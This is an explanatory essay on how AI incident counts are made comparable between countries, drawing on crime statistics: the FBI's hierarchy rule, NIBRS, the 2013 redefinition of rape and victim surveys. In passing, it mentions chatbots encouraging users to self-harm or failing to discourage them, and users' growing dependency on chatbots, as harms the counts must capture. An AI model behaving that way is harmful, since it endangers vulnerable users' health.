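# Counting AI incidents so that figures can be compared between countries: what crime statistics teach

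## What a count of AI incidents measures

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Examples include a fatal crash of a driverless car and a chatbot encouraging a user to self-harm. Some governments now require companies to report the most serious incidents, and several organisations keep running totals, which are hard to reconcile. The AI Incident Database, which editors compile mostly from news articles that contributors send in, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A separate monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reached a total of 435 for a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

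The two projects find and count events differently, so their figures don't show that AI systems did more harm in that one month than in all of 2025. Anyone using such figures to judge whether AI is becoming more harmful, or whether it does more harm in one country than in another, has to know how harms are found and counted.

### From event to number

A harmful event enters a total only if somebody notices it and reports it. An office (a police force, a regulator, the editors of a database) then records the report, classifies it, counts it and publishes the result. Events drop out along the way, and not at random. For crime, *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) divides the process into two phases: a member of the public reports the crime, and the police decide whether to record it. Each phase can leave out different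 people. In the paper's example of Kensington, police tend to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities are less willing to complain.

An AI incident must meet more conditions than a crime before it is counted. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it must survive. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. Recognition is less of an obstacle for burglary, because the householder can usually see what happened, whereas a person refused a bank loan may never learn that a model made the decision. The paper gives the example of a credit-scoring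 model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. By contrast, a fatal collision involving an autonomous vehicle meets nearly all of the conditions.

These losses multiply, so if nine in ten events pass each of six gates, a little over half reach the database. If half pass each gate, fewer than one in sixty do. Slow harms are the least likely to be counted, because they may contain no moment that anyone could report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives growing dependency on a chatbot as an example.

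Companies' own monitoring software also cannot be relied on to detect every incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

The office's own work also affects the figure. Language models increasingly classify the reports, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) says the volume of reports has made human review impractical. The AI Incident Database also keeps adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns, so the figure for 2024 depends partly on when one looks it up.

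### What counts, and as how many

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health;
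- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which takes in financial loss.

The OECD defines an AI hazard in the same words as an AI incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Perset and Aranda class a near miss, an event that almost caused harm, as a hazard. The AI Incident Database, however, admits any "alleged harm or near harm event". A delivery robot that stops just short of hitting a child would therefore count as an incident in the database but not under the OECD's definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus on the term as of July 2025. The OECD's paper leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to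 address, although *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats the 2024 definitions as the basis for reporting across borders.

The provider of an AI system is the organisation that develops it or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its work. When a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, the hospital is the deployer and the tool's maker is the provider. If both must report a misdiagnosis, one event can produce two reports.

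Whether those two reports add one or two to the total depends on the counting unit, which is the thing being counted, such as an event, a victim, an offence or a report. A counting rule is a written rule that sets how many units an event adds, and under which heading. The criminologist Marcelo Aebi collected such rules from forty European countries. Aebi (2008) explains in *Measuring the Influence of Statistical Counting Rules on Cross-National Differences* that police in Scotland count one crime per victim for offences against the person, but one per incident for robbery and theft, however many people lose their property. If a gang of ten robs a bank, most of the forty countries count one offence, but Greece, Hungary, Romania and Switzerland count ten. If a woman reports that her husband has beaten her ten times in six months, eighteen countries count one offence and seventeen count two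 or more. In the other five, the count depends on the type of offence.

For AI, the corresponding rules are mostly missing. Sidhu and colleagues describe two open problems, which are whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes to many people. The OECD's phrase "series of events" permits either answer to the first, and the choice can greatly change the count. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in 2025 of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, they found twelve matching entries. Some concerned one person, while others summarised patterns of behaviour, including an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Using a language model to assess the entries, they estimated that the twelve together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm.

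### Four factors behind every total

One can write any total of this kind as a product:

**recorded count = exposure × harmful events per unit of exposure × recording share × records per event**

A count of AI incidents is the product of four factors. The first is exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. Multiplying exposure by the second factor, the rate of harmful events per unit of use, gives the number of harmful events. The third is the recording share, the fraction of those events that end up in the record. Criminologists call the unrecorded events the dark figure. The fourth is the average number of records per recorded event.

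Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw counts mix up the first three factors, as do Abraham, Chen and colleagues in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The fourth factor is listed separately because duplicates are common. A news monitor may open a second entry when an article about an old event appears weeks later. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, has the same problem with notices to online platforms, since several users can report one incident. Records that match no specific event, such as trend stories that a monitor files by mistake, also inflate the fourth factor.

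The equation is true by definition. If a total changed, at least one of the four factors must have changed, but the equation does not explain why. As an example, two hypothetical countries have equal amounts of AI use and equally safe systems.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses per year) | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harmful events per 10,000 uses | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 1,000 |
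| Recording share | 20% | 30% |
| Records per event | 1 | 2 |
| **Recorded count** | **200** | **600** |

Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 harmful events. A records 200 of them, once each. B records 300, and each produces two records, so B's count is 600 and it appears three times as dangerous as A. If harm in A then doubles to 2,000 events, its count rises to 400, and it still looks safer than B.

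Because the factors multiply, nobody can repair such a figure by adding a fixed allowance for missing cases. The error grows with the number of events. Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of measurement error in models*, treat the error in police-recorded crime rates as multiplicative in just this way, and they advise researchers to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

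log(count) = log(exposure) + log(events per unit) + log(recording share) + log(records per event)

Under-recording of 80% then subtracts the same constant from every value, large or small, which distorts a statistical model much less.

Estimates for chatbots and self-harm suggest how differently the factors can change. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in roughly 2.4 million of those conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, and the share of these conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%. Over the same two years, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two to twelve, even though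 each conversation was probably getting safer.

The evidence shows only that chatbot use probably grew while harm per conversation fell. The estimates apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot on the market. When Mengesha and colleagues allow for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, their model gives this conclusion a weight of only 58.6%.

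### Comparing places and comparing years

The invented countries also show why it is easier to compare figures over time than between places. If harmful events rise by 10% in both countries, from 1,000 to 1,100, and recording habits stay the same, country A's count rises to 220 and country B's to 660. Both counts are still badly wrong as measures of harm, but both have risen by exactly 10%, because the recording share and the number of records per event are the same in both years and cancel out of the year-on-year ratio. They do not cancel out of the ratio between the countries, because their values differ between A and B, so B's count is still three times A's even though both countries had the same number of harmful events.

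For this reason, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, advises users of crime figures to compare trends rather than levels. It states that this assumes a country's recording system stays fairly constant. A change in definition or method causes a break in the series, which means that earlier and later figures are no longer comparable. Eurostat's *Crime and criminal justice statistics* (2024) describes how the office asks countries to declare changes in definitions, methods or counting rules and marks each one as a break.

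A recording share can also drift without any change in the rules. If country A's share rises from 20% to 30% because newspapers have taken an interest in AI, its count rises from 200 to 300 even though the number of harmful events is unchanged. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that reports to the AI Incident Database will increase with public attention but decrease as individual failures become familiar and stop being news. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) similarly argues that willingness to call the police varies between places and over time, and that there is no basis for assuming the resulting errors are random and average out.

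California allows a rare check on the AI Incident Database, because companies that test autonomous vehicles there must report their collisions. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database held between zero and four autonomous-vehicle incidents a month, and the state's register held up to 22 collisions. If the database had captured a steady share of the same events, the two series would have risen and fallen together, but the correlation between them was 0.12. It was weak partly because the numbers are small and partly because the register includes minor collisions, such as scraped bumpers, that seldom make the news. Even so, the comparison makes it unlikely that the database records a constant share of collisions.

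Language and company size also distort comparisons between places. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matches AI incidents to companies' financial filings, notes that databases dependent on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking firms. A country whose press writes in another language may therefore show few incidents for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Where the counts come from, and why crime is a useful precedent

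Figures on AI incidents come from three main sources. Databases built from news reports cover every kind of harm, but only the incidents that journalists choose to write about. Legal reporting duties cover only incidents that meet a threshold. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and California's SB 53 requires them for a narrower class of "critical safety incidents". Sector schemes each cover one technology. California's scheme for autonomous vehicles, for example, requires companies to report the miles they drive as well as their collisions, so a collision rate per mile can be calculated. The other sources generally lack this kind of exposure data.

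Crime statisticians have worked on the same difficulties for about two centuries. France issued annual returns on criminal justice from 1825, and Guerry, one of the first to study them, had to choose a counting unit. He thought the number of people accused came closer to the number of crimes committed. Like harm from AI, crime is partly hidden, its legal definition differs between countries, and thousands of separate officials record it. Prpic and Murphy (2025), researchers at the European Parliament, report that experts accept they may never measure the full extent of crime, and that comparisons over time and between countries need uniform recording under an agreed system of categories. Aebi separates the reasons why figures differ into substantive factors (how much crime there is, and how readily people report it and police record it), legal factors (how the law defines an offence) and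 statistical factors (the counting rules). When he asked the forty countries six questions about their counting rules, he got twenty-six different combinations of answers. Crime statistics are a weaker precedent for measuring exposure, because crime rates usually have population as their denominator, and a country's population changes little from one year to the next, whereas the use of an AI system can triple.

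## The United States: the hierarchy rule and the system that replaced it

The United States has had to make crime figures comparable between its own states, because each writes its own criminal code. An act that counts as burglary in one state may be housebreaking in the next. Since 1930 the country's main crime figures have come from the Uniform Crime Reporting programme, in which local police send figures to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). For most of that time the police followed the hierarchy rule, which counts an event involving several offences only under the most serious one. The FBI has since moved to a system that keeps a separate record of every incident. Because the two systems overlapped for decades, statisticians could measure how many offences the old rule left out.

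### Common definitions for forty-eight criminal codes

The first national figures on crime came from the census. From 1850, enumerators recorded the crime for which each prisoner had been jailed. *Modernizing Crime Statistics* (2016), the first of two reports by a National Academies expert panel, describes how the categories then multiplied. The 1880 census used 231 categories, and by 1890 the tables separated assault by axe from assault by vitriol and assault by pistol. Nobody standardised the entries, so the tables ran to many pages and gave little idea of how much crime there was. They were also published late, and the 1880 volume on crime did not come out until 1888.

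Prison figures were also weak because they included an offence only after an arrest, a conviction and a prison sentence. Britain had started to collect police figures, including offences known to the police, in 1857, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Statistics*, and the statistician Georg Mayr based a study on such figures in 1867. American police chiefs called for such figures in 1871 but did not get them for almost sixty years.

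In 1926 the Census Bureau drafted a manual that sorted crimes under nineteen headings, in roughly descending order of seriousness. If a prisoner was serving time for two or more offences, officials were to classify the prisoner under whichever offence came first on the list. This was an early hierarchy rule, though it applied to prisoners rather than events.

The International Association of Chiefs of Police then set up a committee, which reported in 1929. Starting from the Census Bureau's list, the committee put seven offences into Part I: homicide, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, larceny (theft without force or a break-in) and car theft. It chose these because they were grave, because victims usually reported them, and because the states' definitions, though they varied widely, "were not irreconcilable". All other offences, including fraud, drug offences and minor assaults,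 went into Part II. The committee thought that offenders concealed these crimes too well, or that state laws defined them too differently, for the returns to be comparable. The police would report every Part I offence they knew of, but only arrests for Part II offences.

The police were to apply the common definitions, in the FBI's words, "without regard for local statutes", classifying each event by its facts rather than by the name of the charge. Burglary, for instance, meant unlawful entry into a structure to commit a felony or a theft, whether or not the intruder used force. An officer in a state whose own law required a forced door would still record a burglary if a thief climbed in through an open window.

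The chiefs chose to count offences known to the police because, they wrote, figures on trials, convictions and imprisonment "do not, and cannot, provide an index of crime". The criminologist Thorsten Sellin gave this argument its best-known form in "The Basis of a Crime Index", published in the September 1931 issue of the *Journal of Criminal Law and Criminology*, two years after the chiefs had made their choice. Sellin held that each procedural step between a crime and a figure makes the figure less useful as an index of crime.

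In an invented example, two cities each have 1,000 burglaries a year, and the police in each learn of 500. In the first city, the police make arrests for 100 of them and the courts send 50 burglars to prison. The second city has fewer detectives and a slower court, so it makes 40 arrests and sends 10 burglars to prison. The first city appears to have five times as much burglary as the second if measured by prison figures, but the same amount if measured by offences known to the police, which is correct. The gap in the prison figures comes entirely from the work of the police and the courts. Police figures still miss the 500 burglaries in each city that nobody reported, so they are incomplete even though they are the best official figures under Sellin's principle.

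The police chiefs conceded that the Census Bureau had the better statisticians, but they wanted the Department of Justice to run the programme because it had closer contacts with the police, who could "either grant or withhold crime returns". In 1931 a national commission under the former attorney general George Wickersham instead called for state laws that would gradually make reporting compulsory. It also wanted statisticians at the Census Bureau to process the returns, so that misleading figures would not go out with the government's authority. By then collection had begun, with 400 cities in 43 states taking part in January 1930. Reporting to the national programme stayed voluntary, which made changing the rules much harder ninety years later.

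### How the hierarchy rule works

*Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics* (Rantala 2000), a Bureau of Justice Statistics report, compares the old and new rules. Under the old rules, a police clerk filling in the monthly return had to decide what belonged to one event, find the most serious offence in it, and count that offence in the unit used for its type.

Under the FBI handbook's rule on separation of time and place, offences belong to one event if no significant interval or distance separates them. Otherwise each offence is a separate event, and the clerk counts them all. If a man robs a shop and drives off in a car he steals from outside the door, that is one event, and the clerk counts only the robbery. If he steals the car across town the next morning, there are two events, and the clerk counts a robbery and a motor vehicle theft. The clerk has to judge cases that fall in between.

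The clerk then goes down the following list and stops at the first offence that the event contains.

| Rank | Offence | What adds one to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Murder and manslaughter | Each person killed |
| 2 | Rape | Each victim |
| 3 | Robbery | Each distinct operation |
| 4 | Aggravated assault | Each victim |
| 5 | Burglary | Each premises entered, subject to the "hotel rule" |
| 6 | Motor vehicle theft | Each vehicle |
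| 7 | Larceny | Each distinct operation |

Aggravated assault is an attack with a weapon, or one that causes serious injury, and it includes attempted murder. As the units in the last column show, the old system did not always count one offense per event. If a gunman shoots and injures two people, the clerk counts two aggravated assaults. If he robs two people together, the clerk counts one robbery. Under the hotel rule, breaking into ten rooms of the same hotel counts as one burglary, on the reasoning that the manager will probably report it rather than ten separate guests.

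Some offences fall outside the ranking. The FBI added arson to the programme after 1978, and police report it separately, even when other offences occurred in the same event. Police record a justifiable homicide, such as a police officer's killing of an armed robber, as a murder and then remove it from the count because it was not a crime, but they still count the robbery.

Some agencies made mistakes even with a list this short. The theft of a car with a laptop inside should count as motor vehicle theft, but Rantala found that some agencies ranked larceny higher and so counted too few stolen cars. They probably did this because the FBI's own list of codes numbers larceny 6 and motor vehicle theft 7.

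The hierarchy rule had real advantages when clerks filled in monthly forms by hand. Nobody had to send in details of individual cases, and an event could not inflate the totals just because a prosecutor could bring five charges. But the lesser offences disappeared from the national figures for good, since a monthly total does not record individual events.

### One robbery under both systems

The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS) began in the late 1980s. Police who use it send the FBI a record of each incident, and the FBI works out the totals. The record has 53 items of information in six parts, which the FBI calls segments.

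| Segment | Examples of what it holds |
|---|---|
| Administrative | Incident number, date and hour |
| Offence | Type of offence, whether attempted or completed, weapon, type of location |
| Property | What the offender took or damaged, its value, date of recovery |
| Victim | Age, sex, type of injury, relationship to the offender |
| Offender | Age, sex, race |
| Arrestee | Date of arrest, offence, whether armed |

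An incident has one offence segment for each type of offence and one victim segment for each victim, all linked by the incident number. Each victim segment lists the offences that person suffered and the number identifying the offender responsible, so a reader can tell who did what to whom.

Suppose a man walks into a shop, shoots both clerks and takes $600 from the till. One clerk dies and the other survives with a serious wound.

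The old rule treats these offences as one event because they happened at the same time and place. The event includes a murder, a robbery and an attack that would rank as aggravated assault on its own. The police clerk records only the offence highest on the list, which is murder, and counts it once because one person died. The clerk does not count the robbery or the attack on the wounded survivor.

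NIBRS records the murder and the robbery, but no aggravated assault on the clerk who survived. Robbery includes violence by definition, so under NIBRS rules, police do not report a separate assault if the robber committed it to further the robbery. The exception is killing, which police must always report. The wounded clerk appears as a victim of robbery, with the injury recorded in the victim segment.

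| | Hierarchy rule | NIBRS |
|---|---|---|
| Murders | 1 | 1 |
| Robberies | 0 | 1 |
| Aggravated assaults | 0 | 0 |
| **Total offences** | **1** | **2** |
| Surviving clerk | Not in the offence totals | In the record, with type of injury |

If the robber already had the money and shot the second clerk out of spite, the police could reasonably also report an aggravated assault, and the NIBRS total would be three. Even a system that records every offence therefore needs a written rule about which acts are separate offences and which are part of another offence.

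The old rule could also distort trends. In a city with 100 shop robberies a year, five might end in a death. The old return would show five murders and 95 robberies. If robbers became more violent and ten of the next year's 100 robberies ended in a death, the return would show ten murders and 90 robberies. Robbery would seem to have fallen by about 5%, although there were just as many robberies and they were more dangerous.

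### How much the rule left out

These effects were small in practice. Rantala took incident records that police had submitted through NIBRS, and an FBI computer program applied the hierarchy rule to them to produce the totals the old system would have given. Both sets of figures therefore covered the same events in the same year and differed only in the counting rules. The conversion cannot be reversed, because nobody can recover individual incidents from the old monthly totals.

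Rantala's close analysis of 1996 included only incidents with one victim and one offender. The column of missing offences is the difference between the two counts.

| Offence, 1996 | NIBRS | Hierarchy rule | Missing | NIBRS higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 441 | 441 | 0 | 0% |
| Rape | 4,314 | 4,312 | 2 | 0.05% |
| Robbery | 6,277 | 6,215 | 62 | 1.0% |
| Aggravated assault | 36,110 | 35,958 | 152 | 0.4% |
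| Burglary | 105,852 | 105,305 | 547 | 0.5% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 40,667 | 39,677 | 990 | 2.5% |
| Larceny | 383,256 | 371,632 | 11,624 | 3.1% |
| **All seven** | **576,917** | **563,540** | **13,377** | **2.4%** |

The hierarchy rule removed 13,377 of almost 577,000 offences, and 87% of those removed were larcenies. It removed no murders, because murder is at the top of the hierarchy. It removed 62 robberies, most of them because the robber had also committed rape.

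Even the figure for larceny is too high. More than 8,200 of the incidents were recorded as both a burglary and a larceny. Most should have been recorded only as burglaries, because the FBI's definition of burglary already covers entering a building to steal. Three of the nine states in the data produced 80% of these combinations, though they had only 17% of the larcenies. The figures were meant to ignore differences in state law, but some states' penal codes define burglary as breaking in and nothing more, and so require police to record the theft as well. Other states tell police to record every crime with which a prosecutor might charge the offender. In the three states, the larceny rate was on average 19.1% higher under NIBRS than under the hierarchy rule, compared with 3.4% across all nine. If all 8,200 combinations were mistakes, the number of larcenies that the hierarchy rule left out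 falls from 11,624 to about 3,400, or less than 1%.

Rantala also compared crime rates for 1,131 whole police agencies between 1991 and 1996, counting all their incidents. On average, the overall crime rate was 2% higher under NIBRS. Violent crime was less than 1% higher, and motor vehicle theft was 4.5% higher. Burglary was 0.5% lower because NIBRS extends the hotel rule to rented storage units, so a thief who breaks into a dozen units may add only one burglary to the count. The overall rate differed by 5.5% or less in nine cases out of ten, but in one jurisdiction with more than 25,000 people it differed by 33.8%, far more than the average.

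These figures may not hold for big cities, because no agency in the study served more than 250,000 people. They also cover only the seven offences that the old system already counted. NIBRS collects incident records for 38 more, including fraud, blackmail, kidnapping and vandalism. The old system recorded these offences only when police made an arrest, or did not record them separately. For these crimes, the 1929 decision about which offences to count mattered far more than the hierarchy rule.

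The hierarchy rule, which keeps only one offence per incident, left few of the seven serious crimes out of the count because they seldom occur together. Nearly 98% of the incidents in Rantala's 1996 file contained only one of them.

### The redefinition of rape

Changing a definition can change a figure much more than changing the counting rule. For decades the FBI defined rape as "the carnal knowledge of a female forcibly and against her will". That left out every male victim, as well as oral and anal penetration and attacks with an object. NIBRS had already begun to record several of these offences separately. In January 2013 the FBI adopted a new definition for its national figures. It drops the reference to force and covers penetration of any victim, with a body part or an object, without the victim's consent.

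For several years the FBI published national estimates of rape under both the old and new definitions. This was a parallel run, a period in which figures are published under both old and new rules so that the effect of the change can be measured. For 2013 the estimates were about 82,000 rapes under the old definition and about 114,000 under the new one, an increase of nearly 40%. By comparison, the hierarchy rule had removed two of the 4,314 rapes in Rantala's file.

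The second series is useful for comparing 2013 with 2012. The FBI estimated that there were about 85,000 rapes in 2012 under the old definition. Anyone who compared that with the 2013 figure under the new definition would conclude that rape had risen by a third in a year. Under the old definition, the only one available for both years, it had fallen by about 4%.

A parallel run gives an exact answer only if the same people classify the same events twice. But police agencies switched to the new definition at different times, so the FBI had to estimate both national totals from returns that used a mix of the old and new definitions. The ratio between the totals is also a national average, so it can link the old and new series for the country as a whole, but a city where a larger share of victims are men would need a higher ratio.

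### Thirty years of changeover, and the gap in 2021

NIBRS grew out of a study that the Bureau of Justice Statistics and the FBI sponsored in 1982, according to the bureau's *National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS) Implementation Program*. Police were slow to adopt it. Rantala found that 269 local agencies, serving 4.1 million people, reported through it for all of 1991. By 1996 the number had risen to 1,082 agencies serving 14.8 million people, still less than 6% of the population. About a third of jurisdictions were using it some thirty years after it began, according to the panel's second report, the National Academies' *Modernizing Crime Statistics* (2018).

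Police departments had several reasons to delay joining NIBRS. Nobody could compel them to join, and they needed new software to send in records instead of totals. Many also worried that crime would seem to rise once every offence was counted, a fear that Rantala's study was partly meant to address. Translating state law into the FBI's codes was also difficult. Many states tried to write programs to do it automatically, and at least one succeeded. Others failed because a single offence in their penal code overlapped with more than one NIBRS code, so someone had to classify those cases by hand.

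The FBI stopped accepting the old monthly totals on 1 January 2021, and agencies that were not ready for the new system dropped out of the national figures. Police serving more than nine in ten Americans had sent in returns in earlier years, but for 2021 the share fell to about two-thirds. The New York City and Los Angeles police were among those missing.

The recording share, one of the four factors behind every count, fell suddenly, and it fell most in particular places. The FBI and the Bureau of Justice Statistics filled the gap with estimates. Open Oregon's *Official Statistics*, a chapter of a criminology textbook, notes that this was the first year for which they estimated national crime from NIBRS data. They gave extra weight to the police agencies that had reported, so that each also represented similar agencies that had not, and they published a margin of error with each figure.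 This method works well if the missing agencies resemble those that reported, but it is less convincing for New York, whose police force is unlike any other in the country. The margins were too wide to show whether murder had risen or fallen since 2020.

For 2022 the FBI again accepted data in the old format from agencies that had not yet switched, and coverage recovered. By May 2024, according to Open Oregon, every state could report through NIBRS, and the agencies using it served about 82% of the population.

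The new definition of rape raised the figure by nearly 40%, but the old series continued beside the new one, so anyone could see how much of the increase came from the definition. Dropping the hierarchy rule should have changed most figures by a few per cent at most. But the FBI closed the old system before the new one was ready, and the year of the change became the hardest in decades to compare with any other, almost entirely because police forces were missing from the data.

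### What the National Academies proposed

The National Academies' panel argued in its second report that large gaps would remain even if every police force joined NIBRS, because the system still follows ideas about crime from 1929. The panel thought that corporate fraud, online harassment and pollution that endangers health might now matter as much as robbery and burglary, but the national figures contained little about them. The figures also arrived late, typically ten months after the year ended.

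The panel recommended a new classification, adapted from one maintained by the United Nations, that would divide all criminal behaviour into non-overlapping categories. The chiefs had not attempted this in their 1929 list, because they included only what seemed practical to count. The panel also insisted that the order of its categories, which include homicide and tax evasion, was not a ranking of importance. For the same reason, it wanted the police to record every offence in an incident, not only the gravest.

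The panel also preferred to define crime by behaviour, as socially unacceptable conduct that directly harms or threatens to harm others. Unlike a definition that follows the wording of the law, one based on behaviour can cover a new kind of harm as soon as it appears, without waiting for legislators. The drawback is that such a definition is vague. The National Academies' first report notes that states which describe crime in terms of harm differ in how they word the harm required. Florida and Washington require "substantial" harm or the threat of it, and Texas limits the idea to interests "for which state protection is appropriate". Two officials could apply any of these phrases to the same event and disagree. The panel therefore kept the criminal codes as an anchor and added the word "unlawful" to its description of offences such as gambling, which are legal in some places.

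A new classification does not settle the counting unit either. The first report discusses ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. If a criminal sends the malicious code in a mass email, that could be one incident, or thousands if each recipient counts. If the criminal plants it on a web page, each visit could count as an incident, which might make millions. When a hospital loses its files, the victim might be the hospital, its insurer, or the patients whose treatment is delayed. The panel raised these questions but did not answer them.

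### A voice-clone fraud under a hierarchy rule

A hierarchy rule would be much more harmful for AI incidents than for the seven serious crimes, because a single AI incident often causes several kinds of harm, whereas few burglaries involve an assault. Suppose a criminal copies a young woman's voice from videos online, calls her father, and uses the copy to beg for bail money. The father sends $9,000 and reads out his bank details. He loses the money, he suffers lasting distress, and a stranger now has his private information. The OECD's definition of an AI incident could cover all three, as harm to property, harm to mental health and a violation of rights.

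The old American system would probably not have counted this case. Fraud was a Part II offence, so it entered the figures only if the police arrested someone, and callers like this one are hard to find. NIBRS would count a fraud, although at least three headings in its code list from the 1990s might fit: confidence tricks, impersonation and wire fraud. The property segment would include the $9,000. The distress and the loss of privacy would not be recorded, because the only harm the victim segment records is physical injury and the code list has no offence for a breach of privacy.

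Suppose that an AI incident database records all three harms, but publishes its totals under a hierarchy rule that ranks financial loss first, distress second and breach of privacy third. In an invented country there are 1,000 such calls in each of two years, and every call causes distress. In the first year every victim loses money, and 200 also give away private information. In the second year the banks start to stop suspicious payments and block 400 of them, but the callers seek more personal data, and 600 victims give it away.

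| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every harm counted** | | | |
| Financial loss | 1,000 | 600 | Down 40% |
| Distress | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| Breach of privacy | 200 | 600 | Tripled |
| **Hierarchy rule** | | | |
| Financial loss | 1,000 | 600 | Down 40% |
| Distress | 0 | 400 | Appears from nothing |
| Breach of privacy | 0 | 0 | None |

The published totals show only the trend in financial loss correctly. Breaches of privacy have tripled, but they stay at zero in the totals because each happened in a call that also caused a higher-ranked harm. Distress has not changed, but it seems to start suddenly in the second year. The 400 victims whose banks saved their money were as upset as the others, and were counted under distress only because they had no financial loss to rank above it. A minister who read these totals might well conclude that voice-cloning had become a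 mental health problem and that victims' privacy was safe.

Reordering the list does not help. If distress ranks first, the published totals show 1,000 cases of distress in both years and nothing else, which hides both the banks' success and the growth in stolen data. The harm ranked first gets an accurate trend, but the figures for the others depend on how often they occur without it.

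## Victim surveys and the harm that is never reported

Both of the FBI's systems start from offences known to the police, but victims never report most crimes. Critics of court and prison figures had complained about this "dark figure" of unreported crime since the nineteenth century, according to *Statistics*, but they had no way to measure it.

A victim survey measures unreported crime by asking a random sample of the public what crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. The President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice, which reported in 1967, paid for a national survey of 10,000 households and more detailed studies in three cities. *Criminal Victimization in the United States* (Ennis, 1967) found that nearly half of the crimes in the national survey had gone unreported, although the mix of crimes was much like the mix in police figures.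 In three police precincts in Washington, interviewers found several times as much crime as the police had on record. If about half of the crimes there had been reported, as in the national survey, unreported crime would explain only a twofold gap, so the police had probably failed to record some of the crimes reported to them.

According to Biderman's *Surveys of Population Samples for Estimating Crime Incidence* (1967), victim surveys are difficult mainly because few people become victims in a given period, and those who do often forget the incident. A survey therefore needs a very large sample and has to ask about a short period.

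### How the American survey counts

The first National Crime Survey went to 72,000 households in 1972, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *1972 National Crime Survey* (2020). Its successor, the National Crime Victimization Survey, covers about 240,000 people aged 12 or over in a normal year. In *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, Tapp and Coen (2025) explain that a household stays in the sample for three and a half years, and interviewers question each member every six months, seven times in all. Each interview covers crimes in the previous six months and whether the police found out about each one.

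The survey produces three different totals from the same answers.

| Counting unit | What adds one to the total | Violent crime, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Victimisation | Each time a crime happens to a person | 6.67 million |
| Incident | Each criminal act, however many victims it has | 6.08 million |
| Victim | Each person who suffered at least one crime | 4.15 million |

If a robber holds up two friends together, the survey counts two victimisations and one incident, and if he robs the same man twice, it counts two victimisations and one victim. The 2024 totals for victimisations, incidents and victims all cover the same violence, but the largest is 61% above the smallest.

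Some victims suffer the same crime so often that they cannot describe each occasion. Interviewers then record details of the latest one and ask how many there were, and the survey counts up to ten of them. Such series made up 4.0% of violent victimisations in 2024.

Surveys use a cap because they scale up each answer to represent many people. Suppose each respondent stands for 2,500 people, and one woman says that her partner beat her every week for six months, or 26 times. Without a cap, her answer adds 65,000 assaults to the national total. With a cap of ten it adds 25,000, and if the survey treated the series as one crime it would add 2,500. A cap makes the figures steadier, since one more or one fewer such woman in next year's sample could otherwise look like a change in the national trend. But it removes far more domestic violence than burglary, and if her partner beat her 50 times instead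 of 26, the capped figure would not change.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which began in 1982, used to count at most five incidents in a series of similar crimes against the same victim. In 2019 the Office for National Statistics replaced that limit with a separate one for each type of crime, set at the number that only about 2% of victims exceed. The new limits count much more of the repeated violence while still capping the most extreme answers.

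### New questions, new totals

The American survey's questions have undergone two major changes. Lauritsen and Lopez (2025) explain in *When Crime Statistics Diverge* that new questions in 1992 and 1993 helped people remember more, which raised the rates for some kinds of violence. This broke the series, so the Bureau of Justice Statistics compares figures only from 1993 onwards.

Lohr (2025) points out in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* that the questionnaire still asked about thefts of car stereos and video recorders in 2024. Before replacing it, the bureau randomly split the year's sample, giving half the households the old questionnaire and half the new one, to get two estimates for the same year. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives the results from the new version.

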